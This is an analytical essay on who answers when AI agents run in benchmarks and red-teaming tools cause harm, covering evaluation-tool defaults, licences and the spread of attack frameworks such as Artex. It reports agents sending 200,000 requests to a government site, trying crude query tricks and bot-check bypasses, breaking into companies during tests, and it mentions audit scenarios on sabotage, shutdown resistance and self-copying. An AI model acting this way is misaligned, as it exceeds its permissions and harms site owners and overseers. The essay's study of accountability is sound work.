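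Some benchmarks need the internet because they measure how well an agent can research a question. Google's DeepSearchQA is one of them. Its question 250 asks which of four southern US states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. It tells the agent to use a particular US Department of Education website.

On June 17, 2026, agents sent that website more than 200,000 requests, though in principle the question needs only eight numbers, two for each state. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found the traffic while working with Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI behaviour. The agents tried one code number after another to work out how the site labelled its data. At one point they added a condition that is always true to a query, a crude,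 well-known way to try to get past a database's filters, but it failed. Nobody seems to have asked the agents to hack anything. Cable and colleagues think somebody was grading the agents on whether they could find obscure facts.

Transluce has since published a similar finding from a volunteer. Its *Incident Investigations* reports that five models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past registration and bot checks (tests meant to keep programs out) at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) during public benchmark runs. The volunteer, who posted on October 14, did not establish that any attempt succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the Education Department case, but it involves different models, which suggests that the behaviour is not limited to one company.

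Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, complains that headlines about AI "going rogue" deflect responsibility from the people who prompt the systems, often the AI companies themselves. With a published benchmark, though, prompting involves two parties. Google wrote question 250, and someone else sent it to an agent, gave the agent its tools and chose how many times to run it.

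The operator seems to bear much more of the responsibility than the author. A person could answer question 250 without causing anyone problems, and its wording doesn't call for 200,000 requests. The operator can limit how fast an agent sends requests, block it from particular sites and stop a run that is causing problems, none of which the author can do once the question is public.

The benchmark's author chooses the website for every future operator, which seems enough to create a few modest duties. The author can read the site's terms of use before naming it, and can try to answer the question by ordinary means. If the answer is behind a registration form or a bot check, an agent that respects the barrier will fail and one that gets round it will score. The author should drop or rewrite such a question, because it puts an agent in much the same position as the faulty prompts in AISI's tests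 did.

The author could also tell the site's owner that agents are likely to visit, or supply a saved copy of the pages so that agents don't have to visit the site at all. A saved copy would change the test, though, because finding the right page on the open web is part of what a research benchmark measures. NIST, writing about agents that cheat on tests, says that designers and evaluators can both adapt prompts, configurations and scoring, but that no single fix suits every benchmark. It recommends clear rules in the task prompt. An author can write a rule such as "do not create accounts or try to get past access controls" in one sentence and include it in the text of the question, so that anyone who copies the question also gets the rule. An operator can still delete it, and Anthropic's replays showed how quickly a model can stop following an instruction.

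NIST warns that agents with internet access may find solutions on the sites where people publish benchmarks. Those sites are therefore attractive places to look, even if no question mentions them. After the July breach, Hugging Face added a note for AI agents to the file that tells security researchers how to report flaws in its website. The note, which Willison reproduces, tells agents there is "no need to hack us" and directs them to get their "high score" from the public copy of CyberGym, which supplied many of ExploitGym's tasks.

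### What the affected parties could find out

Hugging Face learned who was behind the attack only because OpenAI found out and came forward. Hugging Face itself could see thousands of actions from many short-lived virtual computers, and the machines directing them kept moving from one online service to another. Booth writes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The company announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

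The agents had used computers belonging to Modal, a cloud company, through a service that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone on the internet. Tracing the traffic would have led an investigator first to Modal and then to this customer, neither of which was running the test, rather than directly to OpenAI. The law also did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. According to Booth, the California and New York disclosure laws apply only to incidents that risk far greater harm.

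The Education Department learned of the traffic from outside researchers, Cable and colleagues, on September 25, 100 days after it occurred. A spokesperson said the department had observed no impact on its services. The agents had sent their traffic through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand, so the department's records would presumably have shown the requests coming from Portugal. The researchers reconstructed the episode from the copies the archive kept of what it fetched.

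More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a clue to the operator, a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of these requests matched the data that question 250 asks for. In an article that Schneier quotes, *The New York Times* attributed the attempted hack to OpenAI's technology. The tag fits that attribution but would be weak evidence alone, since anyone can add it to a web address.

Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute a second case in the same archive to OpenAI. In May and June, Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests connected with divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried attacks. The tactics resembled those of agents that the researchers had already linked to the company, but another operator's agents could have found the same tactics.

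This kind of tracing works only if the agents happen to pass through a service that publishes its records. Another such service is urlquery.net, which scans web addresses for security threats. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used its records to find attempts to hack three public data providers, including an Australian government website. They linked at least some of the activity on the service to OpenAI and found agent activity there from as early as March 6, two months before any that others had reported. Agents that contact a site directly leave traces only in the site's own logs, which few owners have reason to search. The Wikimedia Foundation found edits, heavy traffic and failed attempts to exploit one of its tools only when reports from elsewhere led it to look for agents.

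In the EPA case, Transluce's summary names the models but not the operator. Knowing the model barely narrows the search, because any customer of the provider, or anyone with a copy of a downloadable model, could have started the run. The provider's account records might identify the operator, but the affected website has no access to them. In another of Transluce's cases, agents used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert-level questions. Both the model and the operator are unknown in that case.

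Even operators who know what happened may say little in public. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during one of Irregular's tests, and confirmed it in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It said the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real. In October, Anthropic described its agents' activity on outside websites without naming the sites. Two people with knowledge of the matter told *The New York Times* that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on one of them, a State Department site.

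Epoch AI was in a better position than most, because it could at least name an organisation connected with the test. A site owner who recognises a benchmark question in the traffic can usually identify the benchmark's author within minutes, because the author's name is on it. But the operator, who chose the settings and could have stopped the run, may stay anonymous.

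## What developers promise about configuration and support

Operators choose a test's settings, but they learn what those settings do mostly from the tool's developers. Developers also use documentation, licences and security policies to state what they will take responsibility for when something goes wrong. They promise little in writing, though some do much more in practice.

Besides Inspect, Petri, PyRIT and garak, this section covers Promptfoo and Bloom. Promptfoo is a command-line tool for testing and attacking applications built on language models. Its developer, a start-up of the same name, is now part of OpenAI. Bloom, which Anthropic also released, examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri tests for many kinds of problem at once. Bloom now runs its tests through Petri's framework, so the two share a row in the tables below.

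### Isolation by default

The tools start from very different defaults, according to their public pages in early December 2026.

| Tool | Licence | Isolation and network access by default | Warnings to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | Docker sandbox has no network, unless the operator's own configuration file replaces the generated one | Detailed: network, access to the host computer, security updates |
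| Petri, with Bloom | Open source | Simulated tools; sandbox optional | Model providers may block accounts |
| PyRIT | MIT | None described; optional container for easier installation | None in the container instructions |
| garak | Apache 2.0 | None described; contacts whatever target the operator names | None on the package page |
| Promptfoo | MIT | No sandbox; runs with the operator's own permissions | Treat configuration files as trusted code |

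Some of this variation is unavoidable. Inspect has to confine commands that a model writes, while PyRIT and garak mostly send prompts to a target and read the replies, so they need access to it. PyRIT does come in a Docker container, but only for convenience, mainly so that the operator doesn't have to install Python. Microsoft's *User Docker Installation* covers notebooks, credentials and graphics cards, but not how to limit what the container can reach. A newcomer who knows Docker as Inspect's sandbox could easily assume that PyRIT's container is a sandbox too.

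Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes the open-source tool as "permissive by default". The tool runs any code in a configuration file without a sandbox, so anyone who runs a stranger's test file also runs the code it contains. Promptfoo advises operators to isolate any file, dataset or model they don't trust, and to give that run only the passwords and keys it needs. If an operator ignores this advice and loses data, Promptfoo does not count the loss as a flaw in its software.

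Promptfoo does accept responsibility for some faults, such as the tool running data as code when the operator had not set it up to do so, or failing to apply a protection that its documentation describes. It goes further for its cloud service, where it treats a sandbox escape, or one customer gaining access to another's data, as critical. It seems sensible for Promptfoo to be responsible for the computers it controls and the safeguards it has told people about, and to leave the rest to the operator.

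The UK AI Security Institute gives the most detailed warnings. Inspect checks that Docker has the required features but not whether it has the latest security fixes. The Institute tells users, "You are responsible for using vendor-supported releases and applying security updates". It also warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container, so giving the agent an ordinary user account is no real barrier. Inspect also has a "local" option with no isolation, which the Institute's *Sandboxes* page reserves for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

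Inspect requires an explicit opt-in for one dangerous setting but not for another. By default, it blocks containers from writing to the operator's own files, because an agent with that access could rewrite the configuration and grant later runs more privileges. To allow it, an operator has to add a setting whose name begins with "unsafe". An operator can open the network without any such setting, by writing a configuration file that omits one line. That operator may never learn that the network is open, whereas it would be hard to claim ignorance after adding a setting labelled "unsafe".

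METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, has stricter defaults. Its standard sandbox blocks outbound traffic unless the operator allows it. This rule applies only to the standard sandbox, so an operator who switches to plain Docker gets Docker's own network behaviour. Hawk also keeps the model provider's key out of any container the agent controls, whichever sandbox the operator picks.

### Stated purposes and support

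| Tool | Stated purpose | Where to ask for help | Where to report a security flaw | Current maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Evaluating language models | GitHub | None in the sandboxing guide | UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs |
| Petri, with Bloom | Testing models for concerning behaviour | GitHub | None on the home page | Meridian Labs with the Institute's Red Team |
| PyRIT | Finding weaknesses in generative AI systems | Discord | Microsoft Security Response Center | Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors |
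| garak | Assessing the security of a model or system | Discord, GitHub, an NVIDIA email address | No separate address on the package page | NVIDIA and outside contributors |
| Promptfoo | Evaluating and attacking AI applications | Discord | Private report to Promptfoo | Promptfoo, within OpenAI |

The statements of purpose do little to restrict anyone. Meridian Labs asks people to review the model providers' policies and use Petri "responsibly". NVIDIA's package page for garak contains neither that request nor a reminder to get permission before testing someone else's system.

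Microsoft made a bolder statement when it released PyRIT in February 2024. It encouraged people to try the tool on their "own generative AI application" and wrote that the security professional is "always in control of the strategy and execution". The operator does control the goal and the target. But Microsoft described an exercise on one of its Copilot systems in which its team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies within hours instead of weeks. PyRIT can also write each new prompt in response to the target's last reply. The operator can stop such a run at any time but does not approve each attack.

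Some developers offer more support than their licences suggest. According to NVIDIA's *garak* page, the developers are active on Discord, respond to problems reported on GitHub and can also take questions by email. Promptfoo promises to acknowledge security reports within one business day. Microsoft invites people with no red-teaming experience to join PyRIT's Discord community, where they can ask the maintainers questions. However, none of these developers offers to check an operator's configuration.

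All these channels are for people who use the tool or have found a flaw in it. The owner of a website that someone else tests with the tool has no obvious place to write.

### What "as is" disclaims

Inspect, PyRIT and Promptfoo carry the MIT licence (ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists PyRIT's). In the licence's last paragraph, the developers supply the software "as is", without promising that it works, suits the operator's purpose or avoids infringing anyone's rights. They also refuse liability, on any legal ground, for claims or damage connected with the software or its use.

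Suppose a bug in Inspect leaves the network open in a configuration that Inspect generates, contrary to its documentation, and an agent then damages a stranger's server. Under the MIT license's wording, the publisher would argue that the operator accepted the software as is and that the publisher owes nothing.

Garak's Apache 2.0 licence is longer and more explicit about the user, who is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" the software and takes on the risks. It also has two qualifications that the MIT licence lacks. Contributors accept liability where the law requires it, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A company that passes the software on may also sell its own warranty or support, if it does so in its own name and protects the original contributors from any resulting claims. NVIDIA says many companies have built successful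 products on garak, and those companies can make promises to their customers that NVIDIA does not.

The disclaimers are the developers' own view of what they owe, and courts may not always accept it. Most developers pick a standard licence whose wording long predates AI agents, so the choice is poor evidence of what they think about running an agent on an open network. The disclaimers also may not bind the owner of a damaged server, who, unlike the operator, never accepted the licence.

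The documentation is a better guide to what developers intend to take responsibility for. When the Institute writes that Inspect's generated configuration prevents network access, operators will rely on that, and the Institute presumably wants them to. Under the licence, it won't pay if the statement is false, but it would still be responsible for correcting and explaining the mistake. Promptfoo's policy similarly treats the failure of a documented protection as a flaw for Promptfoo to fix.

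### Petri changes hands

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. It called this evaluation "very provisional" and expected users to refine or replace the scoring. Version 2.0 followed on January 22, 2026, with 70 new seed instructions, and Anthropic invited outsiders to contribute more through GitHub. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May, when version 3.0 was released.

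Anthropic said the transfer would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people would see its results as neutral and credible. The concern is easy to understand because Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model in Petri's first published results, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to the Linux Foundation.

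The announcement did not mention who would maintain versions 1 and 2. Meridian Labs distributes the current version as a package called inspect-petri, so an operator who copied the original repository has to install the new package to get it. Anthropic's January post still links to the original repository and describes it as the place for the latest version.

Anthropic released version 2 of Petri, but the developers who work on Petri day to day are now at Meridian Labs. If a fault turns up in version 2, it would probably be fair for Anthropic to put a warning on its own pages, which Meridian Labs can't edit, and for Meridian Labs to check whether the current version has the same fault. Neither organisation appears to have said publicly how they would divide this work. An operator still running version 1 in December 2026, 14 months after its release, would share the responsibility, though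 less so if nobody had told them about the newer versions.

Garak and PyRIT have changed too. An older copy of NVIDIA's garak page gives the personal address of Leon Derczynski, whose name is still on the copyright notice, while the current page gives a company address. Garak used to collect ten replies to each prompt by default and now collects five, so an operator who runs an old copy but relies on the current page will send the target twice the traffic they expect. PyRIT was under Microsoft's Azure account on GitHub in May 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, and has since moved to the company's main account. Microsoft warns that the example notebooks that come with PyRIT's container may not match the installed version.

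### What Dish changes for the operator

Dish is an add-on to Petri for auditing coding agents. It runs the target model inside a real scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Users can choose Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. The target gets the same instructions and tool descriptions as it would in ordinary use, rather than ones the auditor model invents.

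Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the auditor intercepts most tool calls and simulates the results, as in an ordinary Petri audit. Only tools for planning and bookkeeping run for real, and the scaffold runs in a Docker container. The auditor can also rewrite the scaffold's description of the target's surroundings before the target reads it. With these defaults, a Dish audit should not be able to attack a stranger's server the way agents did in Irregular's environments.

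But an operator can change the defaults. According to Meridian Labs' *petri_dish* reference page, they can "take complete control" of the sandbox configuration, and must then get the network settings right. The page does not specify whether the default container can reach the internet. A programmer who builds a custom audit can also supply the list of tools the scaffold handles itself. Adding the shell to that list would presumably turn simulated commands into real ones, and a colleague who later ran the audit might not notice.

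This mistake would be especially serious with Dish, because Meridian Labs includes scenarios that test whether an agent will sabotage work, resist shutdown or copy itself to another machine. If an operator gave the agent a working shell, it could try these things for real. The realism also makes the agent less likely to suspect a test, and an agent that suspects one may behave better.

The scaffold also adds another supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google update their coding agents on their own schedules, so an operator who doesn't fix the version may audit different software from one month to the next. More realistic audits therefore give operators more duties. A Petri user who keeps the simulated tools mainly has to worry about the provider's rules and the cost, while a Dish user should also check the container's network, the credentials inside it, the list of real tools and the scaffold's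 version.

### The developers' case

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving responsibility with whoever configures a tool. They can't see their users, earn nothing from them and can't test every setup. The operator knows what the test is for and can stop it.

Developers have limited knowledge of how people use their tools. Promptfoo advertises that its evaluations run entirely on the operator's machine and that "your prompts never leave". Its founders could still count users. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month. A publisher with that many active users has good reason to worry about a risky default, even if it knows nothing about any particular run.

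Earning nothing from a free tool is a better excuse for an academic who puts a benchmark online than for a company. Promptfoo had 23 staff and venture capital funding. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying the company to build Promptfoo's testing into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. It also promised to keep developing the free tool. Microsoft and NVIDIA don't charge for PyRIT or garak either, but both benefit when customers trust AI enough to buy it. The Institute has no sales to protect, but the public pays for its work on Inspect.

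The testing argument is the strongest of the three. The UK AI Security Institute lists eight types of sandbox for Inspect, one of which provides no isolation. The institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists others, including one from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. In Meridian Labs' package for the cloud service Modal, a Modal-specific network setting overrides the usual Docker one, so a file can turn the network off in the Docker setting and back on in the Modal setting. Even an unchanged file may not produce the same container twice, because Inspect's default uses a Python image that its publisher updates from time to time.

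Although maintainers can't test every combination of settings, they can all test the default, the setup most likely to matter to beginners, who may not know they can change it.

### Many hands

*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm that involves computers. Many people contribute to a system, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, poor testing and the lack of hardware safeguards that earlier machines had all contributed.

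An Inspect run on Modal involves several parties. The Institute wrote the framework, Meridian Labs wrote the package that connects it to Modal, and Modal runs the computers. Someone else wrote the test and its configuration file, a model provider trained the agent, and the operator started the run. If the network turns out to be open, each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have closed it.

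Nissenbaum recommended keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate. If one party pays the whole bill for a damaged server, the others have nothing left to pay, but each may still owe an explanation. The test's author can be fully accountable for leaving out a line even if the operator is also fully accountable for never opening the file. This is a good answer to the developers' case, which assumes that developers stop being responsible once the operator becomes responsible.

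Nissenbaum accepted that complex software will always contain some errors, but not that this excuses errors that reasonable care would have caught. She wanted the profession to agree on a standard of care so that people could tell the two apart. Under such a standard, nobody would blame the Institute for a clash between two settings in a package that another organisation wrote, but people could blame it for a default that had never worked as described.

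Her complaint about ownership without liability fits free tools less well. She was writing about companies that kept their rights in a program while refusing to accept liability for it. A publisher who uses the MIT licence gives most of those rights away, so it seems fair for that publisher to bear less responsibility than a seller would. OpenAI is somewhere in between, because it gives Promptfoo away but is also building the technology into a commercial product.

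### The cheapest avoider

Even when several parties are accountable, it can be unclear who should have fixed the setting. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to decide in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should, among other aims, reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One method is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" bear the loss. This is the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to prevent the next one.

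In an invented example, a test framework leaves the network open by default. Its maintainer could close it in 10 hours, including testing and a new release. Otherwise, 500 operators must each spend 2 hours finding and checking the setting, for a total of 1,000 hours. The maintainer can avoid the problem in a hundredth of the time the operators would need. The answer depends on the details, though, as these invented variations show.

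| Variation | If the maintainer changes the default | If operators check for themselves | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 operators, as above | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | Maintainer |
| Only 4 operators | 10 hours | 8 hours | Operators |
| 400 of the 500 use their own configuration files and still have to check them | 10 + 800 = 810 hours | 1,000 hours | Maintainer |
| 400 of the 500 need the internet and each spend 3 hours reopening it | 10 + 1,200 = 1,210 hours | 1,000 hours | Operators |

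The conclusion depends more on how many operators need the setting open than on how many use the tool. The two amounts of time are equal at five operators, and almost any published tool has more. With 500 operators, the conclusion reverses if more than 330 of them each have to spend 3 hours undoing the change.

The third row is closest to Inspect, which has a closed default that most operators replace with their own file. Many of those files come with a downloaded test. If 20 test authors had written all 400 files and each spent 2 hours checking them, the total would fall from 810 hours to 50. The test's author would then be the person who could prevent the harm with the least work, but is easy to overlook in a debate about maintainers and operators.

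Maintainers can't know some facts about how their tools are used. NVIDIA can't know whether a garak user has permission to test a particular chatbot, and the Institute can't know which computers an operator owns. The operator already knows these facts or can find out with an email. No default setting can replace that knowledge, so the operator can most easily prevent harm from a badly chosen target, however many operators there are.

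The comparison also assumes that all 500 operators check. Suppose only 100 do, spending 200 hours in total. If one in 100 of the other 400 then causes an accident that takes a stranger 100 hours to repair, the four accidents add 400 hours. The total of 600 hours is lower than 1,000, but strangers now spend two-thirds of it, and it is still far more than the 10 hours the maintainer would have spent.

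If accidents are rare enough, even a 10-hour fix isn't worth making. Irregular gave one accident in 10,000 runs as the upper limit for its own tests. At that rate, if 500 operators each ran a single test, strangers would lose about 5 hours on average, which is less time than the fix takes. If the operators ran 100 tests each, the expected loss would be 500 hours. A maintainer who can't see how often people run the tool can't tell which case applies, but 10 hours is a small amount of work to guard against a loss of 500.

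Calabresi's principle is more useful for deciding who should do the work than who should pay for the damage. A volunteer who was liable for every stranger's server might reasonably take the tool down. If the 500 operators then spent 40 hours each writing their own, that would take 20,000 hours in total, and many of them would make the same mistake with the network. A company that builds a free tool into a product it sells can spare the 10 hours, and it has more to lose by withdrawing the tool.

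## Deliberate misuse and whether publishers share the blame

A safe default or a clear warning helps an operator avoid an accident, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who wants the harm and will change the setting. The attacker is plainly to blame, but it is less clear whether the tool's publisher shares that blame.

Most of the evidence concerns tools that test computer networks, whereas garak and Petri test AI models. Some network-testing tools use AI. The operator names a target and a group of agents looks for ways in, which security professionals call penetration testing when the network's owner has agreed to it. Older tools, such as scanners and password crackers, do similar work without AI. The attackers described below used network-testing tools, so their attacks are evidence about garak and PyRIT only by analogy.

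The analogy is fairly close, though. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that testing AI by attacking it is a branch of the older practice of testing networks the same way. Most AI systems consist of a model inside layers of ordinary software, and attackers target the weakest part. PyRIT, which can test whole applications, is already close to being a conventional security tool.

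### What attackers have used

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, and the attackers relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", such as standard scanners and password crackers, instead of writing their own malware. The code they did write mainly connected these tools to Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, as honest testers would have.

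A year later, attackers could download the connecting software too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names PentAGI, a public framework that gives anyone much of the structure the espionage group had built. A Russian-speaking criminal group pointed an open-source penetration-testing platform at live systems and let it exploit the weaknesses it found. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies it was also extorting, so even a record of responsible reporting doesn't prove that someone is only a tester.

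The best-documented case is Artex, an open-source framework that a Chinese security engineer released on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The operator connects a model and describes a goal in words, and the agents do most of the remaining work. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it against government agencies and many industries. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions caused national scandals.

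Eleven days later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributed much of the rise to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency describing the frameworks as software "originally designed for red teaming being applied beyond its defensive purpose". The NCSC named six frameworks, including Artex and PentAGI, all of which are used to attack networks.

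A framework needs a model to work, so its publisher is never an attacker's only supplier. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran Artex with DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal the keys to other people's AI accounts, then using those accounts to pay for further thefts.

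These accounts establish that attackers use published tools, but they provide much less evidence about how many attacks would have happened without those tools. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the bureau's second notice, on December 5, included no victims' names and no count of incidents.

Evaluation software appears once in Anthropic's cases, as a target. The Russian-speaking group that ran the open-source platform also broke into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and took the vendor's keys for several model providers. It then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. Anthropic does not name the sandbox software, which may have been private. Keeping model providers' keys out of the sandbox, as METR's Hawk does, limits this kind of loss.

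### Taking a tool back

On October 8 the developer of Artex posted a statement denying any link to the attacks. Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", took the code off GitHub and said Artex would become closed-source.

The takedown came too late to stop the spread. Cox spoke to several people who were still offering the code publicly, and the FBI listed modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. ThreatRoundup reports that 8,427 Artex control panels were visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the takedown. These figures show that people had no trouble getting the tool without its author's help, but not that the takedown backfired, since researchers and legitimate testers ran some of the panels and the news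 coverage in those weeks probably attracted many new users.

The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of its tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers used it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

Withdrawal also changes who is responsible. Somebody who offered a copy of Artex for download in late November, after the FBI's alert, became a publisher in their own right. In one respect that person is more blameworthy than the developer, because they knew what people were doing with the tool, whereas in the summer the developer could say that nobody had yet misused it.

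### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

The argument over publishing attack tools is more than 20 years old. HD Moore, an American security researcher, started Metasploit in 2003 as a free collection of working exploits. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and kept a free version. Neither Moore nor Rapid7 tried to control who used it. Instead, Rapid7 generally gave software makers a chance to fix a flaw before it published an exploit, and sometimes set cautious defaults.

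Both precautions were in place in September 2019, when Rapid7 published an exploit for BlueKeep, a serious flaw in older versions of Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix almost four months earlier. By default, the exploit only checked whether a computer was likely to be vulnerable, and users had to enter details of the target by hand to go beyond that check. By early November, attackers were using code from the exploit to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Their attacks often only crashed the target, and the self-spreading outbreak many people had feared did not follow. The precautions didn't prevent misuse, but anyone who had installed Microsoft's fix was safe from it.

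Cobalt Strike, by contrast, is a commercial product that imitates an intruder already inside a network. Raphael Mudge, another American researcher, launched it in 2012. Its current owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals still got it, mostly by cracking the licence protection on stolen copies. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software and linked about 13% to Cobalt Strike and 11% to Metasploit. The commercial tool was therefore at least as popular with attackers as the free one, despite its price and the vetting of buyers.

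Pursuing the stolen copies worked better. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group obtained a US court order against the infrastructure behind them. In June 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency identified 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use, and service providers took down 593 of them within a week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. That is a large fall, although the figure is the company's own and some attackers had moved to other tools, including a free one called Sliver.

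A publisher of free software would find it hard to do the same. Fortra and Microsoft could argue that the criminals were infringing their copyright, but the MIT licence lets anyone copy the software, so an attacker's copy is lawful until the attacker uses it. Fortra also had money for years of investigation and a business to protect. As far as anyone knows, Artex's developer had neither, and could do little more than delete the original.

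### The publisher's defence

In April 2026 Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland, published AVISE, an open-source tool that tests whether people can use prompts to get around an AI model's restrictions. In their paper, *AVISE* (2026), they admit that attackers can use the tool to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. They defend publishing it on the grounds that, if researchers stopped releasing such tools, defensive work would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. The result would be less secure systems, more costly incidents and more power for whoever held the tools.

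This assumes that attackers would have equally good tools without the release. AVISE is a useful test of that assumption because it measures how much it improves on an attack that other researchers had already published. It takes 25 scripted conversations from that attack and adds a second model that adapts the script to the target's replies. AVISE tried both versions on nine models, making 225 attempts with each version. In AVISE's own manual check, the fixed script succeeded 19 times and the adapted one 108 times.

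So the release gave attackers something the earlier publication hadn't. The practical danger is probably small, though, because all nine models were downloadable, and a determined person can retrain a downloaded model to remove its restrictions altogether. The release would matter more if it worked as well on a company's live chatbot with access to customer records.

On network tools, the NCSC says that those AI agents use give a typical attacker "no new capability", but that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because the agents exploit old weaknesses with familiar methods, but work faster than a person, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. An attacker who could already break into one neglected server can now try hundreds. The FBI goes further, and says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run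 complex operations against several targets at once.

Some attackers do not need a published framework. The espionage group of 2025 built its own, and withholding PentAGI would not have hindered it. Less established attackers have also built their own tools. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to build an attack programme aimed at roughly 50 organisations. A single French-speaking activist built a scanner and a framework for managing agents. If students can produce such tools with an AI model's help, keeping Artex private would have delayed attackers less than it would have a few years ago.

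But thousands of people downloaded Artex when they could have built something similar, and some of them would presumably not have built their own if it had not been released. Lempinen and colleagues are right that capable attackers keep their tools whatever publishers do, but their argument leaves out people who have a motive and no tool, to whom release makes the most difference.

### Who gains first

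The defence also depends on defenders using a published tool at least as quickly as attackers do. Attackers were abusing Artex within weeks of its release. In September 2026 David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Martin (2026) noted that month, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. In November the NCSC reported such a rise, which had begun in September.

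The NCSC found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, and judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Defenders didn't need Artex, or any AI, to fix most of the weaknesses. This undermines both the complaint against Artex's publisher and the publisher's defence. If the basic measures were already known, the release gave defenders little that they couldn't have had without it.

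Defenders also benefit unevenly. A bank with a security team can run Artex against its own network and fix what it finds. The FBI says the framework is good at finding systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has shut down. The owners of such systems are among the least likely to have heard of the tool or to have tested their systems with it.

The BlueKeep exploit came out after a fix, so people who learned of the danger could protect themselves. But Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied one of them, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress. A company that runs AVISE may learn that its chatbot fails two tests in three and have no patch to install. The test is still useful, because the company can add filters, restrict what the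 model can reach or postpone the launch. However, an attacker who finds the same weakness may be able to use it for much longer than a flaw in Windows.

Lempinen and colleagues ask users to tell a vendor about a weakness well before publishing it. This is a sensible request to make of researchers, and many will follow it, but it does nothing to stop attackers, who have no plans to publish.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable

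A publisher who could not have expected misuse deserves little blame for it. By the summer of 2026, that excuse was hard to make for a framework that breaks into networks. Criminals had been using Metasploit and Cobalt Strike for years, and in November 2025 Anthropic had described an AI-run campaign built on open-source tools. Artex's developer may well have intended it only for legitimate testing, but still had good reason to expect misuse.

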